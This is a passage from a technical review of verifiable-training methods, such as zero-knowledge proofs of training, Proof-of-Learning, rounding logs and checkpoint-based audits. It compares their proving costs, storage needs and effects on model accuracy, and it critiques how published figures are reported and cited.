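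Proof size is the amount of data the trainer sends and the verifier must receive and keep. Verifier time is the computing time needed to check the proof, and every party that checks it independently must spend that time. Some proofs are interactive, so the verifier must stay online to send random challenges. For Confidential-DPproof, an interactive system from 2024, Liang and colleagues list 100 hours for the trainer and the same 100 hours for the verifier.

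Set-up or offline cost covers work done before a particular proof. Peng and colleagues describe a key-generation step that produces a proving key and a verification key for a given circuit. Depending on the system, the prover, the verifier or a third party may run this step. The trainer also does set-up work by committing to the dataset or the final weights, and can often reuse these commitments in later proofs.

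Set-up can take most of the time in a proof of training. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg et al., 2023) reports a proof for a logistic regression model, a classifier with a single layer of weights, trained on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The final phase took the trainer under 10 minutes and the verifier under half a minute, but an earlier phase, which depends on the data and not on the model, took both close to an hour. Quoting only the final phase therefore leaves out more than four fifths of the trainer's time. The proof data totalled just under 350 MB.

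### From small networks to language models

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because later systems handle models at least a hundred times larger. Two ideas from that period remain in use. Sun and colleagues batch similar operations from different layers and steps into one proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that links the proofs of successive steps together. According to Allen and colleagues, a trainer using ZkAudit, also from 2024, first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and auditors can then request proofs of other facts about both. Liang and colleagues list 328 seconds per training step for ZkAudit on an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters.

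In 2025, researchers turned to LoRA fine-tuning of language models. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts the updates to added matrices, which needs about a tenth as many equations as proving updates to all the weights.

| System | Model and batch | What one proof covers | Prover time |
|---|---|---|---|
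| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | 8 layers, 10 million parameters, batch of 64, on a GPU | One training step | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | One training step, linked to earlier ones | 15 min |
| zkLoRA, Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion parameters, one example, on an 80 GB A100 | One LoRA step | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
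| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Added matrices of rank 8, 2,048 tokens | One fine-tuning step | 16.8 s |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 512 tokens, on a 40 GB A100 | The finished model's loss on one sequence | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s once per model |

The number of parameters explains little of the variation in proving time. zkDL and Kaizen handle networks of about the same size, yet their times differ by a factor of at least 900. Kaizen's network, VGG-11, is convolutional. It applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it does many more multiplications per parameter than a fully connected network. Kaizen's time also includes linking each proof to the previous ones.

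The two fine-tuning systems probably also prove different amounts of the computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, doubling the rank of the added matrices from 8 to 16 raised the proving time from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The rank hardly affects the far larger amount of arithmetic in the rest of the model, so the near-doubling suggests that the proof mostly covers the added matrices, whereas Liao and colleagues' proof covers all the layers.

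Since zkLLMPoT proves only a finished model's loss, its times don't show how long it takes to prove a training step. Liang and colleagues also obtained these times by timing the operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results. The loss on a single sequence of 512 tokens is a noisy measure of a model, and proving the loss on 1,000 sequences would take 11 to 16 hours on one GPU if the time grew in proportion. Liang and colleagues took their measurements while no one else was using the GPU, and they saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users were active.

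### Two versions of one paper

Some papers cite Kaizen's proving time for one step as 22 minutes, and others as 15. Both figures come from Abbaszadeh and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2024.

| | February 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover time per step | 22 min | 15 min |
| Speed advantage over generic recursive proofs | 43× | 24× |
| Memory advantage over generic recursive proofs | at least 224× | 27× |
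| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Verifier time | 103 ms | 130 ms |

Both versions use the same model and batch size. In a note on the July version, Abbaszadeh and colleagues say that they now report results for a tree-based way of combining proofs and have revised their calculations of circuit size. The note doesn't give each change's share of the speed-up.

The revision also changed the comparison with other methods. The February version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* reports that Kaizen takes 22 minutes per step and is 43 times faster than a generic recursive proof, which would therefore take about 16 hours. By the July figures, the generic proof would take 6 hours. Kaizen became faster but its advantage shrank, so a citation that combined the new time with the old advantage would match neither version. Both versions have the same paper number and can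 be distinguished only by date.

Leaving out commitments causes similar confusion. Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds of proving for Kaizen, which matches the 15 minutes, and another 218 seconds for commitments, for a total of more than 18 minutes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives about 250 seconds per step for zkLoRA on OPT-13B. Including the 554 seconds for commitments makes the step more than three times as long.

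### From one step to a whole run

For a run of $N$ steps, the proving time is roughly

$$T_{\text{run}} = N\,(t_{\text{commit}} + t_{\text{prove}}),$$

where $t_{\text{commit}}$ and $t_{\text{prove}}$ are the times for one step. Suppose someone used Kaizen to prove training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. With batches of 16, one pass through the data takes 3,125 steps. At 15 minutes each, the proofs take 781 hours, or about 33 days. A hundred passes would take nearly nine years.

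Fine-tuning needs fewer steps than pretraining. Three passes over 10,000 examples, with one example per step, take 30,000 steps. For the 3-billion-parameter model in Liao and colleagues' tests, committing and proving take 278 seconds per step, so the run needs about 2,300 GPU-hours, or 97 days on one A100. Leaving out the commitments would lower the estimate to 42 days. The trainer can save every step's values and prove many steps at once on different GPUs, which shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of GPU-hours.

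Recursive proofs reduce the verifier's work over a long run. To make one, the trainer writes the verifier's checking procedure as a circuit and proves that earlier proofs pass it. One final proof can then replace all the others. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof for one step is 220 KB and takes 7.6 milliseconds to check on a laptop. For 10,000 steps, separate proofs would total 2.2 GB and take 76 seconds to check, while the combined proof is 2.6 MB and takes 132 milliseconds. The trainer still has to prove all 10,000 steps first, which takes about 47 hours at 16.8 seconds each, and combining the proofs adds more work.

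Kaizen's proof stays at 1.63 MB however many steps the run has. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent networks, where each proof must also cover backpropagation through the sequence. zkDL's batching reduces the size of the commitments for $N$ stacked operations by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, but the trainer still has to commit to every value. A proof that is small and quick to check can therefore still take years to compute.

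### A proposal for frontier-scale training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this work by proving only a sample of the computation. Their example is a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on a budget of \$100 million. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training step. During training, the trainer hashes six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step, and a device trusted by the auditor hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps and random matrix entries. The trainer re-runs those steps and proves that the chosen entries are correct, including the GPU's rounding.

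They estimate the overhead for the trainer at 2 to 10%. Most of it is the slowdown from making the GPUs deterministic, which they measured at 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. Hashing makes up the rest. Their first hashing routine added 1.6 to 3.3%, and they expect an optimised one to add 0.5 to 1.5%. Large runs often split each layer across several GPUs, which could add a further 6 to 10% until someone writes a faster deterministic routine for exchanging data between them.

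Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the proving costs separately. They assume that a GPU-hour costs \$2 and that each GPU can process a million constraints (the individual equations in a proof) per second.

| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one | Number in the suggested mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | \$12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | \$60 | 500 |
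| Six consecutive layers | 11 min | \$360 | 100 |
| All 126 layers, forward and backward | 7 h | \$14,000 | 10 |

The mix costs about \$326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget, so adding it hardly changes the trainer's overhead of 2 to 10%. An auditor who only wanted to check whether the run exceeded a limit on total compute might need \$15,000 to \$25,000 of proofs. But 500 to 1,000 random full-step challenges would cost \$7 million to \$14 million, which is about equal to the trainer's overhead or higher.

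Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their estimate of 2 to 10% with an overhead of about $5 \times 10^5$ for existing methods, which they take from a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues. They put their own design roughly five orders of magnitude lower. The two figures count different work, because the existing methods prove a computation in full, while the 2 to 10% is almost entirely the overhead of preparing for proofs that cover a tiny part of the run.

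At their own price of \$14,000 per step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost \$1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, and would still check only a few thousand entries of each large matrix. That price is for passing 2,048 tokens through the model, whereas a 100,000-step run with the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations they cite would process about 156 million tokens per step. A "full-step" proof therefore seems to cover only a small part of the batch.

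Without sampling, the method would be far more expensive than the ones it is meant to replace. The run contains about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ multiplications, each followed by an addition. At the proposal's estimate of 90 constraints per pair, proving them all would take around $5 \times 10^{17}$ GPU-hours and cost about ten billion times the training budget. The random-point test for matrix products relies on exact arithmetic and fails when the GPU rounds after each addition, so the trainer has to prove every multiplication in a chosen entry individually. The proposal matches the GPU's arithmetic more closely but needs much more computation to prove each operation, which sampling offsets.

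Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the proving speed they assume may be optimistic and that the number of constraints per multiplication could range from 50 to 150. They say nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, and they call this the riskiest part of their plan.

### Proving that the model is near the optimum

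Another way to avoid proving every step is to prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its training data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues developed this approach in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, partly to reduce proving work and partly because step-by-step proofs let a trainer choose among random seeds. The trainer can run the correct algorithm with many seeds, keep the model that suits its purposes, and prove that run honestly. When they tried 1,000 seeds, they found that a trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the predictions that a reference model made with some confidence.

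Their method requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and has a single lowest point. Let $w$ be the trained weights and $w^*$ the optimal ones. If training adds the common penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to a convex loss, then

$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\lambda}.$$

The trainer only has to prove that the gradient at $w$ is small, which doesn't require knowing $w^*$. For example, if $\lambda = 0.25$ and the gradient has length 0.001, the weights are within 0.004 of the optimum. The proof keeps upper and lower bounds on every rounded value, so rounding can make the result less precise but cannot make a false claim pass.

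The trainer computes the gradient over the dataset once, so the proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps. Tan and colleagues report circuits up to 246 times smaller than those for step-by-step proofs when the circuits operate on single bits. They report a reduction of only up to 5 times for arithmetic circuits, which most of the systems above use.

The paper tests the method on logistic regression and support vector machines, both simple classifiers. It also cites work that recasts the training of some neural networks, including certain convolutional and attention-based ones, as convex problems. A trainer of deep networks would have to use one of these formulations to benefit, because the usual loss of a deep network isn't convex. Its gradient can be close to zero at many different sets of weights, some much worse than others.

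## Storage and data transfer

A zero-knowledge proof of training can stay small no matter how long the training run is, and schemes that use attested hardware only need to store signatures and hashes. Schemes based on replay need much more data, because the verifier must have either saved weights to start from or a record of how the trainer rounded its numerical results.

A figure for "storage" can refer to any of four amounts. The trainer writes data during the run, which slows training if the disks can't keep up. It keeps some of this data afterwards, for as long as someone may ask for a check. It sends some to each verifier, so the total traffic grows with the number of verifiers. It also publishes a small amount of data, often a single hash, that commits it to the rest.

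| | Trainer keeps | Trainer sends | Trainer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | Checkpoints and batch records | All of them, plus any private data needed for replay | The encrypted record or its signature |
| Rounding logs | The whole log and a tree of hashes | The whole log | Nothing |
| Verde | A limited number of checkpoints | Hashes and, in some disputes, the inputs of one operator | Nothing |
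| OVIG | The checkpoint at every interval boundary | The checkpoints around the selected intervals | Merkle roots |

Most trainers already save checkpoints so they can resume after a crash, and they delete old ones as they go. Verification may then require no extra writing but much more storage, because the trainer must keep every checkpoint. Jia and colleagues treat one checkpoint per epoch as normal practice and count only additional checkpoints as storage overhead. By that measure, a record with one checkpoint per epoch has no overhead, even if the trainer would otherwise have kept only the last one. The measure also makes little sense for large language models, which are often trained on most of their data only once.

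How long the trainer must keep the data depends on the scheme's purpose. It can delete the checkpoints once the committee has checked the selected intervals in OVIG, or once the client has accepted a result in Verde. It must keep a rounding log for as long as the client may call in an auditor, perhaps months later when the model behaves oddly. An owner who relies on Proof-of-Learning needs the record for as long as anyone else might claim to own the model.

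### Checkpoint size and interval length

For a run of $N$ steps divided into intervals of $s$ steps, the trainer keeps about

$$\frac{N}{s}\,c, \qquad c = b\,P\,(1+m),$$

where $c$ is the size of a checkpoint, $P$ the number of trained parameters, $b$ the number of bytes per value, and $m$ the number of optimizer values per parameter. Plain stochastic gradient descent has $m = 0$. Adam has $m = 2$, because it carries two running averages for every parameter, so its checkpoints are three times as large. The initial weights add one more checkpoint if the verifier doesn't already have them.

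For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, the weights take 32 GB, and a checkpoint that also includes Adam's state takes 96 GB. A run of 10,000 steps needs the following storage.

| Interval | Checkpoints | Weights only | Weights and Adam state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10,000 | 320 TB | 960 TB |
| 100 steps | 100 | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |
| 500 steps | 20 | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 2,000 steps | 5 | 160 GB | 480 GB |

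Jia and colleagues' formula for the size of a Proof-of-Learning record counts only the weights. A verifier who has only the weights cannot correctly replay a run that used Adam, because the first updates also depend on Adam's running averages. The last column is the relevant one for such a run.

Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving 32-bit weights in 16 bits, and report that this adds very little error. This works only for schemes that allow small numerical differences, because a verifier who needs matching hashes has to start from exactly the same bits as the trainer.

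Longer intervals reduce storage proportionally but let rounding differences build up over more steps, which affects how often the verdict is wrong.

### How much a verifier receives

A Proof-of-Learning verifier replays only the intervals with the largest updates, but it must measure the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints to find them. The trainer therefore has to send all the checkpoints, even if the verifier replays only a few intervals.

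If the dataset is private, the trainer can publish hashes of the examples and reveal only those that the verifier needs. Jia and colleagues estimate the expected amount as

$$|D|\left[1-\left(1-\frac{Qs}{S}\right)^{E}\right],$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, $Q$ the number of intervals replayed per epoch, $S$ the number of steps per epoch and $E$ the number of epochs. Their image classifiers trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. A verifier who replayed one 12-step interval per epoch would repeat only 3% of the training but would see 99.8% of the examples, because each epoch puts different examples into the interval. Delaying the release of the data does little to keep it private in a run with this many epochs.

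Random selection needs much less data, as OVIG's figures show. In Su and colleagues' modelled run, each checkpoint holds 24.9 million 4-byte parameters, or 99.6 MB. Saving one after each of a million steps takes 99.6 TB, which they report as 90.6 TiB (a TiB is $2^{40}$ bytes, about 1.1 TB). If the trainer saves one every 2,000 steps instead, it keeps 501 checkpoints, including the initial one, totalling 46.5 GiB. The reported 1,996-fold saving is the ratio of the two checkpoint counts, 1,000,001 to 501.

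Each committee member needs the checkpoints at both ends of every selected interval. Neighbouring intervals share a checkpoint, so a member who audits a fraction $\phi$ of the intervals needs about $2\phi - \phi^2$ of all checkpoints. At $\phi = 5\%$, that is 9.75%, which reproduces the reported 8.83 TiB per member for one-step intervals and 4.53 GiB for 2,000-step intervals. The trainer sends this amount to each of the five members, for a total of about 23 GiB with the longer intervals.

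These totals are small because the job trains less than 1% of the model and uses plain gradient descent. The first row below has the published figures. The other rows are calculated the same way for Adam and for training all 4 billion parameters.

| Trained parameters and optimizer | Kept, 1-step intervals | Kept, 2,000-step intervals | Sent to each member, 2,000-step intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
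| 24.9 million, plain gradient descent | 90.6 TiB | 46.5 GiB | 4.53 GiB |
| 24.9 million, Adam | 272 TiB | 139 GiB | 13.6 GiB |
| 4 billion, plain gradient descent | 14,600 TiB | 7.3 TiB | 0.71 TiB |
| 4 billion, Adam | 43,700 TiB | 21.9 TiB | 2.1 TiB |

Full training with Adam needs about 480 times as much storage as the published example. That is still feasible with 2,000-step intervals, but each committee member would have to download more than two terabytes to check a twentieth of the run.

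The 4.53 GiB figure also excludes the base model. Members replay steps through all 4 billion parameters, so they need the frozen weights. These take 8 GB even in a 16-bit format, so a member who doesn't already have the model downloads more data for it than for the evidence. Members also need the training examples for the selected intervals.

OVIG stores very little data on the blockchain. It records the model, data and checkpoints only as Merkle roots, and the acceptance boundary as two lists of 23 percentiles. The blockchain fee hardly changes with the interval length, because a Merkle root takes 32 bytes however many checkpoints it covers. The model and data themselves must be publicly available elsewhere, so OVIG in this form doesn't suit a client with confidential data.

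*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also checks random parts of the run, but aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every instance of it. For $E$ epochs and a model of size $|W|$, it reduces communication from order $E|W|$ to order $E + |W|\log E$. The first term doesn't depend on the size of the model, as would be expected if the trainer sent a short hash for each epoch. The second corresponds to sending full weights for only about $\log E$ selected stages. If the trainer also puts down a deposit comparable to its reward, the second term falls to $|W|$. These expressions leave out constant factors, so they don't give a number of gigabytes. They also cover only what the parties send, not what the trainer stores. A trainer that doesn't know which stages the verifier will select still has to keep all the checkpoints or be able to recompute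 them.

### Rounding logs

The size of a rounding log depends on how many values the layers produce, not on how many parameters they have. The trainer logs one of three entries ("down", "up" or "ignore") for every layer output in the forward pass and every gradient passed back between layers. Five such entries have $3^5 = 243$ possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of one byte, so each entry takes 0.2 bytes. Before further compression, the log takes about

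$$0.2\,N B V \text{ bytes},$$

where $B$ is the number of examples per batch and $V$ the number of logged values per example. The formula in Srivastava and colleagues' paper multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of epochs and also by the batch size. That gives too large a total unless the size of the dataset is in batches instead of examples.

One of their smaller tests supports the simpler formula. They report 106 KB for one pass of logistic regression over 262,144 records. With one logged value per record in each direction, the formula gives $262{,}144 \times 2 \times 0.2$ bytes, or 105 KB.

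The compressed logs for the paper's two larger jobs take 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB per step for ResNet-50. Rounding to 26 bits gives the lower figures because it produces more "ignore" entries, which makes the logs compress better. ResNet-50 has a fifth as many parameters as GPT-2 but a log about five times as large, partly because a convolutional network produces many outputs per parameter.

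ResNet-50's complete log grows to more than 7 TB over 100 epochs of about 780 steps each, although the model's 32-bit weights take only 92 MB. VGG-11's log grows by 1.2 MB per step, so after two steps it is larger than Kaizen's entire proof for a comparable network.

Large batches make logs even less attractive. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding up the layer widths gives roughly 3 to 4.5 million logged values per token, depending on which operations count as layers. With 32,768 tokens per batch, the log would take about 20 to 29 GB per step before compression, or 200 to 290 TB over 10,000 steps. Saving checkpoints with Adam's state every 500 steps would take about 2 TB over the same run.

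The auditor needs only about 20 of the 92 million entries logged per step for GPT-2. Recording the positions and rounding directions of those 20 would take around a hundred bytes, but the trainer can't yet predict which values another GPU will round differently. Srivastava and colleagues see better prediction as the main way to reduce storage.

### The 140-fold claim

Srivastava and colleagues state that, for GPT-2, Proof-of-Learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as their logs. They compare 2.78 GB of model weights per step with 18 to 20 MB for their logs. The ratio depends on what a checkpoint contains and how often the trainer saves one.

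They don't explain how they arrived at 2.78 GB. The weights of a 117-million-parameter model take only 0.47 GB in 32 bits. Storing the weights and both of Adam's averages in 64 bits would take $117 \times 10^6 \times 3 \times 8$ bytes, or 2.81 GB, which is close to the reported figure. That the checkpoint holds all three in 64 bits is an inference from this arithmetic, but it fits their method, which trains in 64-bit numbers. A Proof-of-Learning trainer doesn't need 64 bits and would save a smaller checkpoint.

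The claim also assumes that the trainer saves a checkpoint after every step. If the trainer saves a checkpoint of size $c$ every $s$ steps, checkpoints need $c/s$ of storage per step. The two methods need equal storage when $s$ equals $c$ divided by the log size per step, which is also the ratio of checkpoint storage to log storage when $s = 1$. Checkpoints need less storage than logs at longer intervals.

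| Contents of a GPT-2 checkpoint | Size | Ratio to the log for one step |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2.78 GB | 139–154 |
| 32-bit weights and Adam state | 1.40 GB | 70–78 |
| 32-bit weights only | 0.47 GB | 23–26 |

Even if a GPT-2 checkpoint takes the reported 2.78 GB, logs need more storage than checkpoints when checkpoints are saved more than about 154 steps apart. Jia and colleagues usually saved one per epoch, or every 390 steps in their tests. At that interval, GPT-2's logs would take about 2.5 to 2.8 times as much storage as the 2.78-GB checkpoints and 15 to 17 times as much as 32-bit weights. For ResNet-50, the log for one step is about as large as the 32-bit weights (92 MB), so logging essentially doesn't reduce storage compared with saving those weights after every step.

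Proof-of-Learning's tolerance has to grow with the interval between saved weights, whereas a rounding log lets the auditor reproduce the weights exactly. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have a reason to assume that Proof-of-Learning saves the weights at every step, which keeps the tolerance low. Their claim is fair for a client who needs that much precision from Proof-of-Learning, but it doesn't apply to Proof-of-Learning as Jia and colleagues proposed to use it.

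The same paper claims an 85-fold saving for the logistic regression model, based on 9.2 MB of weights per training step. That figure seems much too high. A model with 1,024 features has about a thousand weights, which take 8 KB at 64 bits each. Saving them after each of the roughly 130 steps in the pass would take about 1 MB in total, ten times the size of the log.

Su and colleagues make the opposite comparison and find that rounding logs need 1,149 times as much storage as OVIG. If this figure is for 2,000-step intervals, like their other main figures, the log takes about 57 MB per step. Each OVIG checkpoint takes 99.6 MB, so with one-step intervals OVIG would need more storage than the log. The two papers assume different intervals, one step and 2,000 steps, and this choice largely determines which method needs less storage.

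Arun and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues for the 18 MB per step, but mistakenly attribute it to the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of the one with 117 million. This makes the logs look about 13 times smaller relative to the model than they were.

### Storing hashes and recomputing the rest

If honest runs give identical bits, the parties can compare hashes instead of weights. Srivastava and colleagues' GPT-2 job has about 2,150 steps, and storing one 32-byte hash every five steps takes up 14 KB. Jia and colleagues considered a tree of hashes for Proof-of-Learning but rejected it because of rounding differences. They mention hashes that stay the same for similar inputs as a possible solution, but it would be hard to find one similarity bound that works for all intervals and run lengths.

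A hash can show that two trainers disagree, but nobody can recover the weights from it. To resolve a dispute, the trainers need the weights from just before the disputed step, so they must either have saved them in a checkpoint or recompute them. Verde's multi-level checkpoints let trainers choose how much to store and how much to recompute.

For example, a run of 10,000 steps might have 20 checkpoints, one every 500 steps. In a dispute, both trainers re-run the 500 steps before the first mismatch, hashing a checkpoint every 25 steps. They then re-run the 25 steps before the first mismatch in those hashes, hashing the result of each step. Each trainer re-runs 525 steps, or about 5% of the job, to identify the disputed step.

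For an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints of 32-bit weights take 640 GB, in line with Arun and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the trainers re-run only about 1% of the job, but each must store 3.2 TB. Resuming from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, which for Adam raises the totals to 1.9 TB for 20 checkpoints and 9.6 TB for 100.

Storing 100 checkpoints instead of 20 takes five times the space. It saves each trainer about 4% of a run, but only if there is a dispute, so 20 checkpoints or even fewer are probably better when disputes are rare. Trainers also need space for the new checkpoints they make during a dispute, though they can delete those outside the disputed interval.

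The referee receives very little data during this search. Twenty hashes take 640 bytes, compared with 32 GB for a single set of weights. The referee needs actual numbers only if it has to recompute a disputed operator. For the largest matrix multiplications, Arun and colleagues suggest splitting the work into matrix-vector products, which need only dozens of megabytes each.

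## Effect on the trained model

Some verification schemes leave the trained model exactly as it would have been, and others change how the trainer computes it.

| What the trainer does differently | Schemes | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Saves and hashes checkpoints | Proof-of-Learning, OVIG | None |
| Runs the job on protected processors | Attested hardware | None |
| Adds numbers in a fixed order | Verde with RepOps | Different rounding |
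| Computes in higher precision and rounds each layer's output | Rounding logs | Different rounding |
| Uses fixed-point numbers and approximates some functions | Most zero-knowledge proofs of training | Possible loss of accuracy |
| Adds identifying examples to the data | Schemes that mark a model so its owner can recognise it | Possible change in what the model learns |

The table assumes the trainer runs the same number of steps with and without verification. On a fixed budget, however, a slower run completes fewer steps. The 67% slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured for Llama-1B would leave enough money for only 60% of the steps, which could harm the model far more than any rounding. To compare schemes fairly, evaluators therefore need to state whether they hold the number of steps or the budget constant.

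### Changes in rounding

Fixing the order of additions replaces one acceptable rounding with another, much as moving the job to a different GPU does. Srivastava and colleagues compared the effects of changing the GPU and changing the order of the training data, using ten pairs of models for each. The average distance between the models' weights was 133.2 when the data order changed and 1.1 when the GPU changed. The distances between their outputs were 5.3 and 0.26, respectively. Most clients accept any random data order, and the effect of a different GPU is small by comparison. These distances don't translate directly into differences in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues also note that models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers to individual inputs.

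Their own scheme rounds more than ordinary training does. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, reaching 90.7% test accuracy, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare for one epoch. When they rounded layer outputs to as few as 26 bits, they saw no change in accuracy, so they plotted test loss, which also changed little. They don't state how many runs this comparison used.

The result is plausible because 26 bits is still quite precise. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 23 bits after its leading digit, and rounding to 26 bits sets the last 6 of these to zero, leaving 17. The bf16 format, common in training large models, stores only 7. Neighbouring values are therefore about a thousand times closer together after this rounding than in bf16.

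### Fixed-point training

A fixed-point system stores a real number $x$ as the integer nearest to $Sx$, where $S$ is the scale factor. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) points out that the order of additions then doesn't matter. But neighbouring fixed-point values are $1/S$ apart everywhere, while floating-point values are closer together near zero, where many gradients lie.

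With $S = 2^{15}$, the gap between adjacent representable values is about 0.00003. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 0.001 should change a weight by 0.00001, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. A gradient of 0.002 should change it by 0.00002. Rounding to the nearest value makes this 0.00003, but integer division makes it zero because it drops the remainder.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, tested several design choices for ZkAudit, their proof system for image classifiers and recommenders. Replacing rounded division with integer division lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (how often the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels) by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points for three versions of MobileNet v2, a small image model. The test used existing models, so it is only indirect evidence about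 training.

Softmax also had to be adapted to integer arithmetic. With a scale factor of 1,000, exponentials of 0.5 and 1 become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Integer division of 500 by 1,500 gives zero instead of a third. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues multiply by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333, representing 0.333. They also subtract the largest input from every input before taking exponentials, to keep the exponentials small. Without their version of softmax, training failed because intermediate values went outside the range that the proof could handle.

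With these methods, they fine-tuned MobileNet v2 on three image datasets in fixed-point and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for XGBoost, which builds a classifier from many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tried 50 and 100 trees at depths of 4 and 5, so the XGBoost rows below give ranges over four settings.

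| Model and dataset | Floating-point accuracy | Fixed-point minus floating-point | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2, skin diseases | 39.0% | −0.5 points | Not stated |
| MobileNet v2, flowers | 80.4% | −0.7 | Not stated |
| MobileNet v2, cars | 50.4% | −0.6 | Not stated |
| XGBoost, breast cancer | 97.7–98.0% | −0.88 to −0.29 | 10 per setting |
| XGBoost, credit default | 81.7–82.1% | −0.04 to +0.25 | 10 per setting |
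| XGBoost, forest cover, 50,000 records | 82.2–86.1% | −0.31 to +0.25 | 10 per setting |
| XGBoost, forest cover, 100,000 records | 82.2–86.3% | −0.32 to +0.20 | 10 per setting |
| XGBoost, Adult (income) | 87.1–87.2% | −0.96 to −0.74 | 10 per setting |

Melissaris and colleagues conclude that fixed-point XGBoost matches the ordinary version to within 1% and within statistical error. The first claim holds for every row, but the second is doubtful for the Adult dataset, where the fixed-point version did worse in all four settings. The largest gap was an error rate of 13.9% instead of 12.9%, or about 7% more mistakes. The breast cancer results were also worse in all four settings, but that dataset has only 569 records, and the reported accuracies fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 342, which would make the largest gap three answers. On the other datasets, the fixed-point version did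 better about as often as it did worse.

Melissaris and colleagues ran each setting ten times, with the same split into training and test data for both methods, and observed negligible variation between runs. They don't say what differed from one run to the next. If every run used the same split, the ten runs repeated nearly the same measurement and couldn't show how much the gap between the methods depends on which records were in the test set.

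Number format may not be the only cause of the gaps. The fixed-point version also approximates the sigmoid function with straight-line segments and divides each feature's range into bins of equal width. Ordinary XGBoost can choose bins that hold similar numbers of records, which may work better for a skewed feature such as investment income. Isolating the effect of fixed-point arithmetic would require running a floating-point version with the same bins and approximate sigmoid.

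Accuracy also depends on how much computation the trainer is willing to use for the proof. In ZkAudit, a larger scale factor requires larger lookup tables. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of $2^{12}$ and 328.3 seconds with $2^{15}$. The image classifiers came within 0.7 points of 32-bit accuracy at $2^{15}$ and did worse at lower scale factors. Quoting the accuracy at $2^{15}$ alongside the proving time at $2^{12}$ would make the system look better than it is.

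Some work on proofs of training gives little or no information about accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on an eight-layer network and CIFAR-10 with a scale factor of $2^{16}$. Their experiments section reports proving times, verification times and proof sizes, but not accuracy. They checked that no value overflowed, but a model can learn poorly even without overflow. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, zkDL and Kaizen also avoid softmax by training classifiers with a squared-error loss, which changes the training objective. The quantitative tables in Peng and colleagues' survey also compare times and proof sizes, not accuracy. The University of Waterloo's project page covering zkDL, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, lists adapting models to fixed-point arithmetic while preserving accuracy as future work.

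Letting the model adapt to rounding can reduce the loss. Peng and colleagues describe a system called Hydra that rounds the weights of the lowest layers, freezes them and retrains the rest of the network, then repeats this for the layers above. The upper layers can then compensate for errors in the lower ones, but this requires more training.

### Which model the proof covers

A trainer might train a model in floating-point arithmetic, produce a proof for a separate fixed-point run, and deliver the floating-point model. The proof would be valid but would not guarantee anything about the delivered weights. Two runs on the same data can produce models with similar accuracy but different behaviour, and a dishonest trainer could alter the delivered model without changing the proven one.

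The simplest remedy is to use the fixed-point model and check that its weights match the commitment in the proof. Melissaris and colleagues' protocol works this way, and it requires every split and leaf value in the trees to be exactly what fixed-point training would produce, so a model from ordinary XGBoost would generally fail the check. The client gets a proof about the model it uses but accepts any loss of accuracy from fixed-point training.

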